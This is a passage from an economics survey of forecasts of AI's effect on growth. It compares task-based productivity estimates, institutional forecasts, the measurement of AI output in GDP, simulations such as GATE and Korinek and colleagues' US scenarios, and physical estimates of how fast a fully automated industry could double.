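Aghion and Bunel have a better case on profitability. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which found that replacing human work was profitable for that share of vision tasks at the prices of the time. Acemoglu keeps the share fixed for ten years, in effect assuming that AI won't get cheaper. According to the study, the share would reach about 50 percent in ten years if costs fell by 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if they halved each year. Aghion and Bunel chose the slower decline, based on the recent trend in the price of computing.

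To estimate the saving, Acemoglu averages a 40 percent gain among analysts and a 14 percent gain among customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel add a 56 percent gain among programmers, which he had left out because the experiment's task was so narrow. They also replace the 14 percent with 25 percent, the gain that customer service staff reached after a few months.

Acemoglu thinks even 27 percent may be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Savings should be smaller on tasks where a good decision depends on context. In his 2024 draft, he lowered the ceiling to 0.53 percent over ten years for this reason.

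The labour shares differ only because Aghion and Bunel took theirs from that draft. Acemoglu later changed the share from 57 to 53.5 percent, which is enough to explain why his published ceiling is 0.66 percent rather than 0.71.

Aghion and Bunel combine the lowest and highest inputs they found in the literature and get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year. They also tried a method that uses no task data. Annual labour productivity growth would rise by 0.8 percentage points if AI matches the boost from computers in the United States after 1995, and by 1.3 points if it matches the boost from electricity in Europe in the 1920s. In both methods, the extra growth ends once everyone has adopted AI.

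### How the inputs have aged

AI has become cheaper much faster than either forecast assumed. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that the price of AI output at a fixed level of performance has been falling by about 94 percent a year. At that rate, the same work costs less than 1/200 as much after two years. Firms still have to pay to install AI, check its work and reorganise around it, so cheaper AI doesn't make every exposed task profitable to automate. But the assumption that the profitable share stays fixed at 23 percent is hard to defend.

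AI can also do more than it could in 2023. The exposure ratings from that year describe language models that mostly answered questions, whereas people now hand whole tasks to AI agents. Korinek and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of Anthropic's model Claude in which about three quarters of the use through its programming interface looked like automation, meaning that the user delegated a task and the model did it.

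The same authors have updated the formula's inputs to mid-2026. They estimate that AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks, that people use it 10 percent of the times those tasks come up, and that it cuts costs by 26 to 36 percent (0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms). With a labour share of 60 percent, AI would so far have raised TFP by about 0.25 to 0.4 percent. If the ten-year gains in the two older forecasts arrived evenly from mid-2024, Acemoglu's would have reached 0.13 percent by mid-2026 and Aghion and Bunel's 1.4 percent. The new estimate is thus two to three times Acemoglu's figure and about a quarter of Aghion and Bunel's. However, new technologies usually spread slowly at first, and the cost savings are assumptions based on trials and leading firms.

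Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario for 2030 has nearly the same inputs as Acemoglu's forecast, but reaches a gain of 0.7 percent in six years instead of ten. In their extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, people use it for those tasks 60 percent of the time, and productivity more than doubles when they do. TFP then rises by 13.4 percent. GDP rises more, by 32 percent, because investors also increase the capital stock by 56 percent.

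With larger inputs, the task method gives much higher forecasts. In the US, 62 percent of workers have jobs that consist mainly of mental work. Suppose AI did or assisted all of that work and made it five times as productive, roughly the gain that Anthropic researchers estimated from conversations with Claude. With an elasticity of 0.5, TFP would rise by 59 percent, or 4.7 percent a year if the rise took ten years. Low forecasts from the task method therefore reflect cautious inputs.

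### The institutional forecasts

The main institutions use variants of this method or borrow results from it. In the table, the OECD figures come from Cunningham's summaries.

| Institution | Date | Extra growth per year | Measure | Place and period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | December 2024 (history) | 0.25–0.6 points | TFP | US, ten years |
| OECD | June 2025 | 0.4–1.3 points | labour productivity | US and UK, ten years |
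| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | 0.15 points on average, 0.2 at the peak in 2032 | productivity and GDP | US, to 2035 |
| World Bank | June 2026 | 0.6, 1.0 or 1.9 points | TFP | world, 2026–2039 |

The OECD's economists add two effects to the basic formula. Cheaper output in one industry lowers costs in the industries that buy from it, which increases the gain, while Baumol's cost disease reduces it. They assume a 30 percent saving on affected tasks. In several of the other G7 countries, the gains are up to 50 percent smaller than in the United States and Britain, because finance and information technology make up less of their economies and they may adopt AI more slowly.

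The Penn Wharton Budget Model counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, which covers 42 percent of current jobs. It keeps the assumption that 23 percent of exposed work is profitable to automate, so AI affects about 10 percent of GDP. Savings start at 25 percent and rise to 40 percent, and 40 to 50 percent of workers use AI by the end of the first decade. Multiplying 10 percent of GDP by a 30 percent saving and 50 percent adoption gives 1.5 percent, which matches the published gain by 2035. Its economists warn that they had little data on AI's early effects. Their very preliminary estimate is that AI could reduce US government deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035.

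The World Bank's scenarios are illustrations rather than new estimates. The lowest uses the midpoint of published studies, and the next uses the optimistic ones. The third isn't based on task data. It assumes that world TFP growth rises from 0.8 to 2.7 percent a year, matching the best decade on record in any economy. Adding each scenario's gain to the Bank's estimate of 2.2 percent for the world's potential growth this decade gives total growth of roughly 2.8, 3.2 and 4.1 percent. The Bank considers these upper bounds because the scenarios assume that poorer countries gain as much as rich ones.

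That assumption is generous, though jobs data published since make it look less so. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. But AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, close to the 18.7 percent in high-income countries. Whether AI does so will depend on electricity, internet access and skills.

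Goldman Sachs stood by its 2023 forecast a year later. Its economists had assumed no boost from AI before 2027, so growth through 2026 can't confirm or refute the forecast. Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, said in June 2026 that AI could significantly raise productivity and growth over the coming decade, according to The National's *Goldman's chief economist optimistic about AI impact on growth* (2026).

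### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts savings on tasks that people already do. A drug that cures a previously untreatable disease doesn't make any existing task cheaper, so its value isn't counted. The Penn Wharton economists say they leave out new products and improvements in quality.

Most task-based forecasts also ignore the possibility that AI will speed up research. Aghion and Bunel leave it out of their figures but think it could raise growth permanently. They caution that scientists still have to test the millions of new materials an AI system may suggest. Korinek and colleagues include research and find that it matters little by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. In their model, research spending rises only as fast as GDP, and its benefits take decades to accumulate. They also leave out some of the feedback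 between research and automation, so they describe the result as a probable lower bound.

A more immediate problem is that exposure studies record only what AI could do at the time. If AI becomes able to do another task the following year, the forecast still assumes it can't. According to Cunningham, IMF economists who applied Acemoglu's method to Europe looked only five years ahead because the method doesn't capture longer-term transformation. Forecasts based on language models also leave out robots, so they include almost no gain in construction, cleaning or transport.

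Some omissions make the forecasts too high. Aghion and Bunel worry that a few large companies control the data and computing power AI needs and could keep out new competitors. They think the dominant internet firms similarly raised productivity growth at first but later discouraged rivals from entering.

### Adoption and productivity so far

In 2024 Goldman Sachs put the share of US companies using generative AI in regular production at about 5 percent. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau surveys showing that 18 percent of firms used some form of AI in late 2025. Those firms were larger than average and employed 32 percent of workers. The 5 and 18 percent figures measure slightly different things, but adoption clearly rose fast. Both overstate how much work involves AI, since a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for one task a week, so Korinek and colleagues put actual use at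 10 percent of the occasions when AI could help.

National statistics show little effect so far. Korinek and McKelvey wrote in May 2026 that US growth had remained moderate and that productivity figures had "barely ticked up". Most of the forecasts would predict this. An extra 0.07 or 0.15 percentage points a year is too small to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs of productivity growth, and even 0.68 points would be hard to identify after two years.

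The data can't yet rule out fast growth either, because Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios differ by only a few tenths of a percent of GDP before mid-2026. Almost all the divergence comes after 2027. Until then, the share of work done with AI and the time it saves will be more informative than GDP.

### Spending on data centres

AI can also raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre counts as investment. The World Bank expects this to be AI's main effect on growth in the near term. But GDP includes only what a country produces itself, so statisticians subtract imports. If a US company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips and equipment, the project adds $4 billion to US GDP.

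A large share of AI hardware is imported, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) concludes that AI investment has contributed less to US growth than the headline spending suggests.

Data centre construction also adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. If companies spend $400 billion one year and the same amount the next, the second year's spending still counts towards GDP but adds nothing to growth. A construction boom does not show that AI is useful either, because building work counts towards GDP even if the finished data centre stands idle. Productivity gains come later, when other businesses use the computing power to produce more with the same workers. Strong GDP growth during the building boom is therefore weak evidence for any of the task-based forecasts.

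### Measuring AI as its own economy

Korinek and McKelvey suggest that GDP may also miss part of what AI produces. They imagine that all US data centres and AI laboratories are on an island, which buys electricity and labour from the mainland and sells AI services back to it. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it buys. (Korinek also works at Anthropic's research institute, but did this study in his other roles.)

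Korinek and McKelvey start with the electricity that AI data centres use, work out how many hours the chips must have run, and multiply those hours by each chip type's rental price. This gives $219 billion of computing in 2025, up from $37 billion in 2023. They assume that companies divide computing evenly between developing models and running them for customers, because hardly any data on the split exists. They then add a 50 percent markup on the computing that serves customers.

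| Part of the AI economy in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
| AI services sold | 164.4 |
| Minus electricity | 11.9 |
| Minus labour for AI services | 11.0 |
| Minus data centre labour | 0.4 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.7** |

This total is about as large as the revenue of US passenger airlines, and it grew by about 145 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Growth is far higher after adjusting for quality. For a model of given ability, the price per token (a fragment of a word) fell about 35-fold a year. Answers became 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price of an answer fell about 16-fold. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed to train a model of given performance by about two thirds a year. With these adjustments, AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent, or 27-fold, in each of the two years.

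National accounts barely show this. The $250 billion is less than 1 percent of US GDP, and Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) points out that statisticians already count AI that people buy and sell. They largely miss improvements in its quality. Most AI is an input to something else. When an insurer uses AI to process claims, the final product in GDP is the insurance. If the insurer gets much better AI for the same money, GDP rises only if the insurance becomes cheaper or better in a way that statisticians record. Statisticians adjust for quality cautiously, and treat price falls of even 20 to 30 percent a year as exceptional. AI activity is also scattered across many industry categories, and free chatbots bring in no revenue to count.

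If all of the quality improvement had carried over to final products, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey present this as an upper bound. The true figure is probably far lower, because their adjustment relies on test scores, and someone who asks an easy question gains little from a model that can answer a hard one. They don't claim that the error is currently large enough to change headline growth much. Economists once suspected that GDP was missing the value of the internet too, and found that it did miss some, but too little to explain the slowdown in productivity growth.

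The effect could grow if AI replaces workers on a wide scale. AI companies now compete mostly with one another, so prices fall almost as fast as quality improves, and revenue grows much more slowly than output. Once AI competes mainly with human wages, its price could fall more slowly or even rise, and the growth in its capacity would show up in GDP, perhaps abruptly. A policy brief from the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE, 2026) therefore urges statistical agencies to start separate accounts for AI now, so that governments can see the sector's capacity growing before it affects tax revenue or interest rates.

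## Simulations of the transition to advanced AI

The task formula gives the total gain from AI over a chosen period, and growth theory gives the rate an economy might approach after full automation. Neither describes the years in between, so researchers use simulations to estimate GDP for each year. They specify how AI's abilities, its use and investment change over time, choose starting values that match today's economy, and have a computer calculate the results.

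In *GATE*, a simulation of the world economy that Epoch AI released in 2025, investment determines how capable AI becomes. A recent simulation by Korinek and colleagues instead assumes how capable and widespread AI will be in 2030, then calculates the effects on the US economy.

### From computing power to growth

*GATE* has three modules that form a loop. Spending buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and automation raises output, part of which pays for more computing power.

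The AI development module converts dollars into effective compute, computing power adjusted for improvements in software. At the start of 2025, a dollar of chips performs about 10^18 operations a year. Research on chips and software raises that number up to fixed limits, with diminishing returns. Better software speeds up every existing chip, while better chip designs improve only newly bought chips.

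Expanding computing capacity quickly is expensive, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. With the model's default settings, adding 10 percent to the world's computing capacity in a year raises the price per unit by about a third, and doubling it raises the price to ten times the normal level. Doubling all other capital in a year raises its price to only 1.5 times the normal level. Chips also lose 30 percent of their capacity a year to failure and obsolescence, compared with 6.5 percent for other capital. These settings look strict, since the capacity of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months without a price rise near tenfold, though the simulated orders are far larger. The model therefore produces fast growth even while assuming that chips are hard to supply.

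The automation module ranks tasks by the computing power needed to train an AI system that can do them. AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start, more once effective compute passes about 10^30.5 operations, and all of them at 10^36.5. Between those two points, each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points. Companies can make up for some missing training by spending more on running the system. If they do this as much as the model allows, automating 30 percent of tasks takes a training run about 5,000 times as large as the biggest one at the start of 2025, and automating all tasks takes one about 200 million times as large. Better software counts towards both figures.

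The same module sets the cost of a digital worker, meaning enough computing power to match one person on a task. At the initial price of chips, a digital worker needs about $1 million of hardware for the hardest task and about 50 cents' worth for a task 30 percent of the way up the ranking. When AI can barely do that easier task, the cost can be 100,000 times higher, or about $50,000, but it falls quickly as companies train larger systems. AI labour on the easier tasks soon becomes almost free, which is a major reason growth accelerates long before full automation.

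The macroeconomic module calculates output from tasks and capital, using a version of the production function from growth theory. An imaginary planner divides that output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to make people as well off as possible over many decades. In the default version, the planner knows in advance exactly how AI will develop.

### The default run and what slows it

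These settings produce the 23 percent growth in 2027 that Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The simulated investment is just as hard to believe. The planner would have put $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output, into AI in 2025, while the model's authors estimate that the major AI companies spent roughly $200 billion in 2024. The planner invests so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could eventually do all of their work.

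Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the model's prediction for AI investment in 2025. They first assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, which barely changed the prediction. They then assumed that investors doubt whether AI will get past 30 percent of tasks, which lowered it to about 15 percent of world output, still far above the real figure. They suggest that real investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may not know what it would cost to automate physical work. They see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. The possibility that the model is wrong deserves more weight, because 2025 investment is one of the few results that readers can already check, and the model missed it by a wide margin.

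Users can slow growth by raising the computing power needed for full automation, making tasks harder to substitute for one another, or raising land's share of income from its default of zero. They can also cap training runs or tax chips to imitate regulation. Even when Potlogea and Ho combined their two changes to investment with a ban on displaced workers moving to other tasks, growth became explosive around full automation.

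Some omissions make the model's growth too slow. For example, it leaves out AI's effect on research outside chips and software, because including it could make future consumption infinite, which would make the planner's problem very hard to solve. Leaving out possible shortages of training data makes growth too fast.

### Three scenarios for the United States

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company that sells AI, but they say the views are their own. Their estimate of how much work AI currently affects relies on records of how people use the company's model, Claude.

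The economists divide workers into two groups. AI affects only the tasks of managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, who make up 62 percent of employment. For each scenario, they choose how many tasks AI affects, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it saves, and how often it replaces a worker instead of assisting one. They also choose how many new tasks appear for people and how easily displaced workers find other jobs.

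The dollar figures below come from a chart in Brown (2026), *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. The other results are for the start of 2030, and growth figures cover the preceding twelve months.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
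| Cost saving where people use AI | – | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI use that replaces a worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **GDP, trillions of dollars** | **33.6** | **34.1** | **36.3** | **44.4** |
| **GDP growth** | **2.0%** | **2.4%** | **5.4%** | **15.4%** |
| Capital, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

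Over four years, the modest scenario adds about ten months' worth of ordinary growth. Growth in the substantial scenario is slightly faster than the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Growth in the extreme scenario has no precedent in US peacetime history.

In that scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, so all the additional income goes to owners of capital. Pay in mental work is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been, while pay in other jobs is 34 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9 percent of GDP would fully compensate the mental workers.

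Brown points out that the scenarios leave out recessions and political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres or demands to pause AI. The scenarios therefore describe growth without major new restrictions. They also leave out the possibility that unemployed people spend less, causing further layoffs, one of the problems Moll and Imas raise.

### What produces 15 percent growth

The speed of adoption matters most. On the curves that Korinek and colleagues use for the extreme scenario, the share of all work that people do with AI rises from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to about 7 percent at the start of 2028, 17 percent at the start of 2029 and 30 percent at the start of 2030. Almost half of the increase comes in 2029, and the 15 percent growth also occurs in that year.

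Additional capital accounts for more of the 32 percent gain in GDP than higher TFP does. In logarithms, which allow the contributions to be added, the gain is 28 points. Capital contributes about 20 points and TFP about 13, while unemployment subtracts about 5.

This scenario requires so much capital because AI mostly replaces people, and the machines that replace them have to come from investment. According to the paper's formulas, GDP would be about 43 percent higher than without AI if displaced workers found new jobs immediately. If AI saved just as much on every task but only assisted workers, the gain would be about 21 percent.

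The supply of capital is also the least convincing part of the scenario. The model starts with $3.50 of capital for every dollar of annual output, so 56 percent more capital in 2030 means about $66 trillion of machines, buildings and software on top of normal investment. That is about half of what the United States would produce between mid-2026 and 2030. Americans would have to cut consumption drastically or borrow heavily from abroad. The model doesn't specify where the savings come from, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at past rates would provide. They argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

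They also test other assumptions about how strongly investors respond to higher returns. In their main version, a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital brings in 3 percent more capital. The table compares the extreme scenario in 2030 with the path without AI under other assumed responses.

| Extra capital per 1% rise in its rental price | GDP | Average wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
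| 3% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| No limit | +43.3% | +30.1% |

With the weakest response, growth from mid-2026 to 2030 averages about 7 percent a year instead of 10. This scenario is probably more realistic, but it still requires almost $40 trillion of additional capital.

Wage-setting affects GDP less, but it largely determines whether mental workers face lower pay or unemployment. If pay in mental work adjusts immediately, it falls 42 percent below its path without AI, and only 2.6 percent of mental workers are unemployed. If pay adjusts very slowly, it ends up 2.8 percent above that path, but 24 percent of mental workers are unemployed. The GDP gain is 37 percent with immediate adjustment and 29 percent with very slow adjustment.

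### What US adults expect from AI

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Korinek and colleagues in August 2026. The survey asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new occupation. It did not ask respondents to forecast growth.

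About a quarter of respondents said AI could already build and maintain a software product, and 58 percent expected it to be able to by 2030. Nineteen percent said it could already run a small online business without employees, and 52 percent expected this by 2030. Respondents were most divided on whether AI would make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, with 39 percent expecting one by 2030 and 40 percent saying it never would.

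Korinek and colleagues converted the answers into inputs for their model. For the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, the median result is growth of 5.3 percent in the year to January 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results runs from 3 to 10 percent.

The conversion depends heavily on the list of eight tasks. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of them, which the economists translate into 71 percent of mental work. But when the survey asked mental workers about their own jobs, the median respondent said AI would be able to do 27 percent of their hours. Replacing 71 percent with 27 percent, and keeping the other median answers, lowers the task formula's TFP gain by 2030 from 4.6 percent to 1.8 percent. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the public expects growth of 5 percent.

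### From 15 to 30 percent

Korinek and Suh's 2024 paper is an earlier attempt to estimate the timing of the transition. In its model, as in *GATE*, growing computing power lets AI do increasingly complex tasks. The paper's 18 percent growth rate depends on full automation and on how willing people are to postpone consumption. Using *GATE*'s value for that willingness raises the rate to about 25 percent, with no change in the technology.

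| | *GATE*, default | Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Korinek and Suh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | World | United States | Advanced economy |
| Work AI does at the growth rate shown | 50–70% | 30% | 100% |
| Physical work | No separate treatment | AI does none by 2030 | Machines do all of it |
| Innovation | Chips and software only | All research, but little effect by 2030 | None needed for the final rate |
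| Capital supply | Planner chooses; fast expansion costs more | Rises with the return on capital | Savers choose |
| Growth | Above 30% | 15.4% | 18%, indefinitely |

The share of work that AI does explains most of the gap between 15 and 30 percent growth. When AI does 30 percent of the work, growth is 15.4 percent in one model and just over 20 percent in the other. Growth reaches 30 percent only when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Mental occupations make up 62 percent of US employment, so getting close to 70 percent of tasks would also require machines that do physical work.

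The cut-off in 2030 hides part of this similarity. If the extreme scenario's curves continued past that year and displaced workers found jobs immediately, growth would peak a little above 20 percent in 2031, then decline as AI ran out of mental work to take over.

The difference between the two models at 30 percent automation comes mainly from cheap AI labour and plentiful capital. The next table starts with the extreme scenario and adds one change at a time. Korinek and colleagues report the first two GDP figures, and their formulas give the other two.

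| Assumptions | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Average growth per year from mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme scenario | +32% | 10% |
| Unlimited capital at today's return | +43% | 13% |
| Displaced workers also find jobs at once | +58% | 16% |
| AI work also costs nothing | +104% | 24% |

The last change adds the most, and *GATE* comes close to it for easy tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI work costs 45 percent as much as human work in 2030, partly because people still have to check it and reorganise around it. Whether the costs of checking and reorganising persist therefore matters more for growth than the price of computing.

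The elasticity of substitution matters much less here than in the debate over full automation, where it sharply divides economists. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the 58 percent gain to about 50 percent. With only 30 percent of work automated at moderate savings, the remaining tasks do not yet hold output back much.

### What calibration can establish

Economists calibrate a model by choosing its parameters to match measurements, such as labour's share of income or the rate at which unemployed people find jobs. This keeps the simulation consistent with the present economy. It also lets economists calculate what an assumption about AI implies and which assumptions affect the results most.

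No economy has ever automated 30 percent of its work within four years, so nobody can measure how one would behave. Korinek and colleagues use ordinary job moves to estimate how easily people change occupation, then assume that switching becomes four times as hard in the extreme scenario because so many people would be looking for new jobs at once. The computing power needed for full automation is even less certain. The default in *GATE* is based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and the permitted range runs from 10^33 to 10^41 operations, a factor of 100 million.

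A good match with today's data is also no evidence for fast growth, since all three US scenarios start from the same data.

Both models also leave out damage that very fast growth could cause. *GATE* limits computing so that its waste heat does not overheat the planet, but it includes no other environmental harm. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because people tend to respond to greater efficiency by producing and consuming more.

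The US scenarios can be tested soon. Korinek told Brown that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are rising. In the paper's modest scenario, people would do about 2 percent of all work with AI at the start of 2028, compared with about 4 percent in the substantial scenario and 7 percent in the extreme one.

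## Physical estimates of how fast automated industry could double

The highest growth forecasts, 80 percent a year and more, come from researchers who ask only how long mines, factories and power stations would take to build a second set of themselves if robots and AI did all the work. In growth theory, the answer depends mainly on output per unit of capital. Erdil and Besiroglu needed this ratio to be about 4.5 times today's to get 30 percent growth from saving 20 percent of output. Researchers can estimate output per unit of capital from government records of what each industry buys and owns.

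### How fast capital can reproduce itself

Suppose a stock of equipment produces enough each year to replace whatever wears out, plus extra output worth 80 percent of the stock's value. If the owners reinvest all of that extra output in more of the same equipment, the stock grows by 80 percent a year. If they reinvest half and consume the rest, it grows by 40 percent.

The calculation has to cover a whole supply chain, because no real machine copies itself. For example, in an economy with 100 identical machines, 50 might make steel and the other 50 might use it to assemble new machines, two each per year. That adds 100 machines a year. If 20 old machines wear out in that time, the stock grows by 80 percent.

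Now suppose 80 of the machines make consumer goods, ten assemble machines and ten make steel. This economy builds only 20 machines a year, just enough to replace the worn-out ones, so it doesn't grow. The technology is the same as in the first case, and only the mix of industries differs. Today's economy resembles the second case. People consume about four fifths of output and most investment replaces worn-out capital, because extra factories would have no workers to run them.

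The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1930s how to find the fastest-growing mix for any number of industries. If x is the list of what each industry produces in a year, all of that output must go to one of three uses:

x = Ux + Wx + gCx.

U contains the materials each industry uses up per unit of output, W the replacements for its worn-out capital, and C the capital it needs. The last term is the new capital that lets every industry grow at the same rate g. If all output is reinvested, the value of g that solves this equation is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate the economy can sustain with those production methods.

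The numbers for U come from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The method assumes that a ton of steel always takes the same inputs, which is less certain in a radically changing economy than in an ordinary one.

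### Doubling about once a year

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to full automation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts. He used the 2017 US tables, which he reduced to 398 industries, and official figures on each industry's equipment and buildings. He then added two industries that replace workers, one making robots and one running data centres.

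Binder reports continuously compounded growth rates. At his central rate of 0.59 a year, output rises by 80 percent over twelve months, because new machines start building others before the year is over. The table converts his results into ordinary yearly growth. Each row adds a limit to the row above it, and every row except the last assumes that all output is reinvested.

| | Today's working hours | Round the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
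|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 84% | 134% | 297% |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost | 75% | 120% | 253% |
| Costlier mining and energy | 67% | 101% | 232% |
| Delays before new capital is usable | 57% | 80% | 159% |
| People consume part of the output | 26% | 38% | 77% |

These rates are far above the 28 percent that the simple growth model gave for an economy that saved everything. That model used $3 of capital for every dollar of yearly output, but much of a country's capital is housing, which produces no machines. The equipment, commercial buildings and public infrastructure in Binder's data are worth about $34 trillion, or less than $2 for every dollar of yearly US output. Many factories also stand idle at night and on weekends, so robots could get more output from the existing buildings and equipment.

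The fastest-growing economy would consist largely of heavy industry. Construction would rise from 5 to 20 percent of output, machinery from 1 to 17 percent, and primary metals from under 1 to 7 percent. Robots and data centres would together make up only about 2 percent. How quickly this economy doubles therefore depends mostly on how much steel, concrete and machinery it takes to make more of them.

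In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000. If it does work worth $30 an hour, 24 hours a day, all year, it earns about $260,000 a year and pays for itself in six weeks. A server that costs $425,000, including its building and power supply, replaces more than a hundred workers. The server estimate is much less certain because it depends on how much computing power it takes to match a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of 10,000.

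In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AI Frontiers, August 2026), Binder says even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But in the series, a tenfold rise cuts growth with round-the-clock operation from 120 to 58 percent a year, which is still explosive but only about half as fast. The series' figures already include a correction from 9 May 2026, in which Binder modelled the robot and computing industries more realistically and growth came out moderately lower.

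The last row of the table matters most for comparison with other forecasts. Binder sets saving with the same kind of formula that gave Korinek and Suh their 18 percent:

growth = (r − ρ) / θ.

The rate r is the von Neumann rate, which already allows for wear. His results match a discount rate ρ of 0.10 and a preference for steady consumption θ of 1.5. People then reinvest about 55 percent of output when industry runs round the clock, and growth falls from 80 to 38 percent a year. With today's working hours, growth is 26 percent, just below the threshold for explosive growth. So output doubles every year only if factories run round the clock and their owners reinvest nearly everything.

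The AI Frontiers article also says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, or grow about 52 percent a year. This figure seems to leave out delays and resource depletion, since the series gives a longer doubling time of about 26 months even with slightly more reinvestment.

The results are not specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries and found rates from 48 percent a year in Germany to 97 percent in France, after excluding Britain and Ireland because of faulty data. The average was 72 percent, the same as the US rate in that data set.

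In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets producers choose other known methods. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Owners who expect the economy to double every year would also prefer cheap equipment that wears out quickly to machines that last for decades. Because US industry has spent seventy years replacing workers with machinery, older methods often need less capital. Once robots do the work, a 1947 steel mill that needed fifty workers could be a better investment than a 2017 mill that needed five. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months, or annual growth of about 170 to 640 percent. He calls this part a "grab bag" of effects and is confident only about the savings on space and services for human workers.

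### Starting from today's economy

All these rates describe an economy that has already shifted to heavy industry. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long the shift would take if robots could do all work from the first day. He keeps people's consumption at or above its present level, and uses electricity and other utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

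Machinery and metal production would double within months, since they start small. Power production would grow much more slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital. If producers reinvest half of all output and new capital takes six months to come into use, power production doubles in 4.3 years (average growth of about 17 percent a year) and again in another 2.3 years (about 35 percent a year). Even with robots ready to do every job, growth in power production would be well below the explosive threshold for the first four years. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth.

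Investing far less in robots delays the boom by only about seven years in a scenario Binder imagines. A separate robot economy receives a fixed share of GDP as investment each year and reinvests everything it makes. If that share is 13 percent, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1 percent, doubling takes about twelve years. The smaller robot economy receives 130 times less money, but it can make up the difference by doubling seven more times, and each doubling takes about a year.

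### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar made an earlier, rougher estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025). They expect physical production to speed up in three stages: first AI directs human workers, then robots run factories without people, and finally very small machines build almost anything.

In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would double workers' productivity, that better management would triple output, and that office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. Together that is roughly a tenfold increase, which they think could happen within a few years.

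That estimate is probably much too high. The best firms tend to employ the best workers, so multiplying the first two gains counts some of the advantage twice. Ten times the output would also need about ten times the materials, and probably many more machines. Binder expects far less from better management. He cites US statistics in which a plant near the top of its industry produces about 50 percent more than an average plant from the same inputs, and he assumes that AI could close only a third of that gap.

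For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a population of robots would need to double. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. They use two methods:

- US manufacturers add value each year equal to about half of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running factories at night under better management might cut this to a year or less.
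- A humanoid robot costing $100,000 could do $240,000 worth of manual work a year and so pay for itself in five months. Because the robots would also have to build new factories, the time rises to one or two years. Cheap AI engineers might bring it back down to about a year.

The estimate is rough, since the main text gives a doubling time for robots of about a year and the appendix ends with "a few years". It is also not independent of Binder's estimate, because Binder helped suggest the first method. Binder's version is more complete because it includes the capital in the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers.

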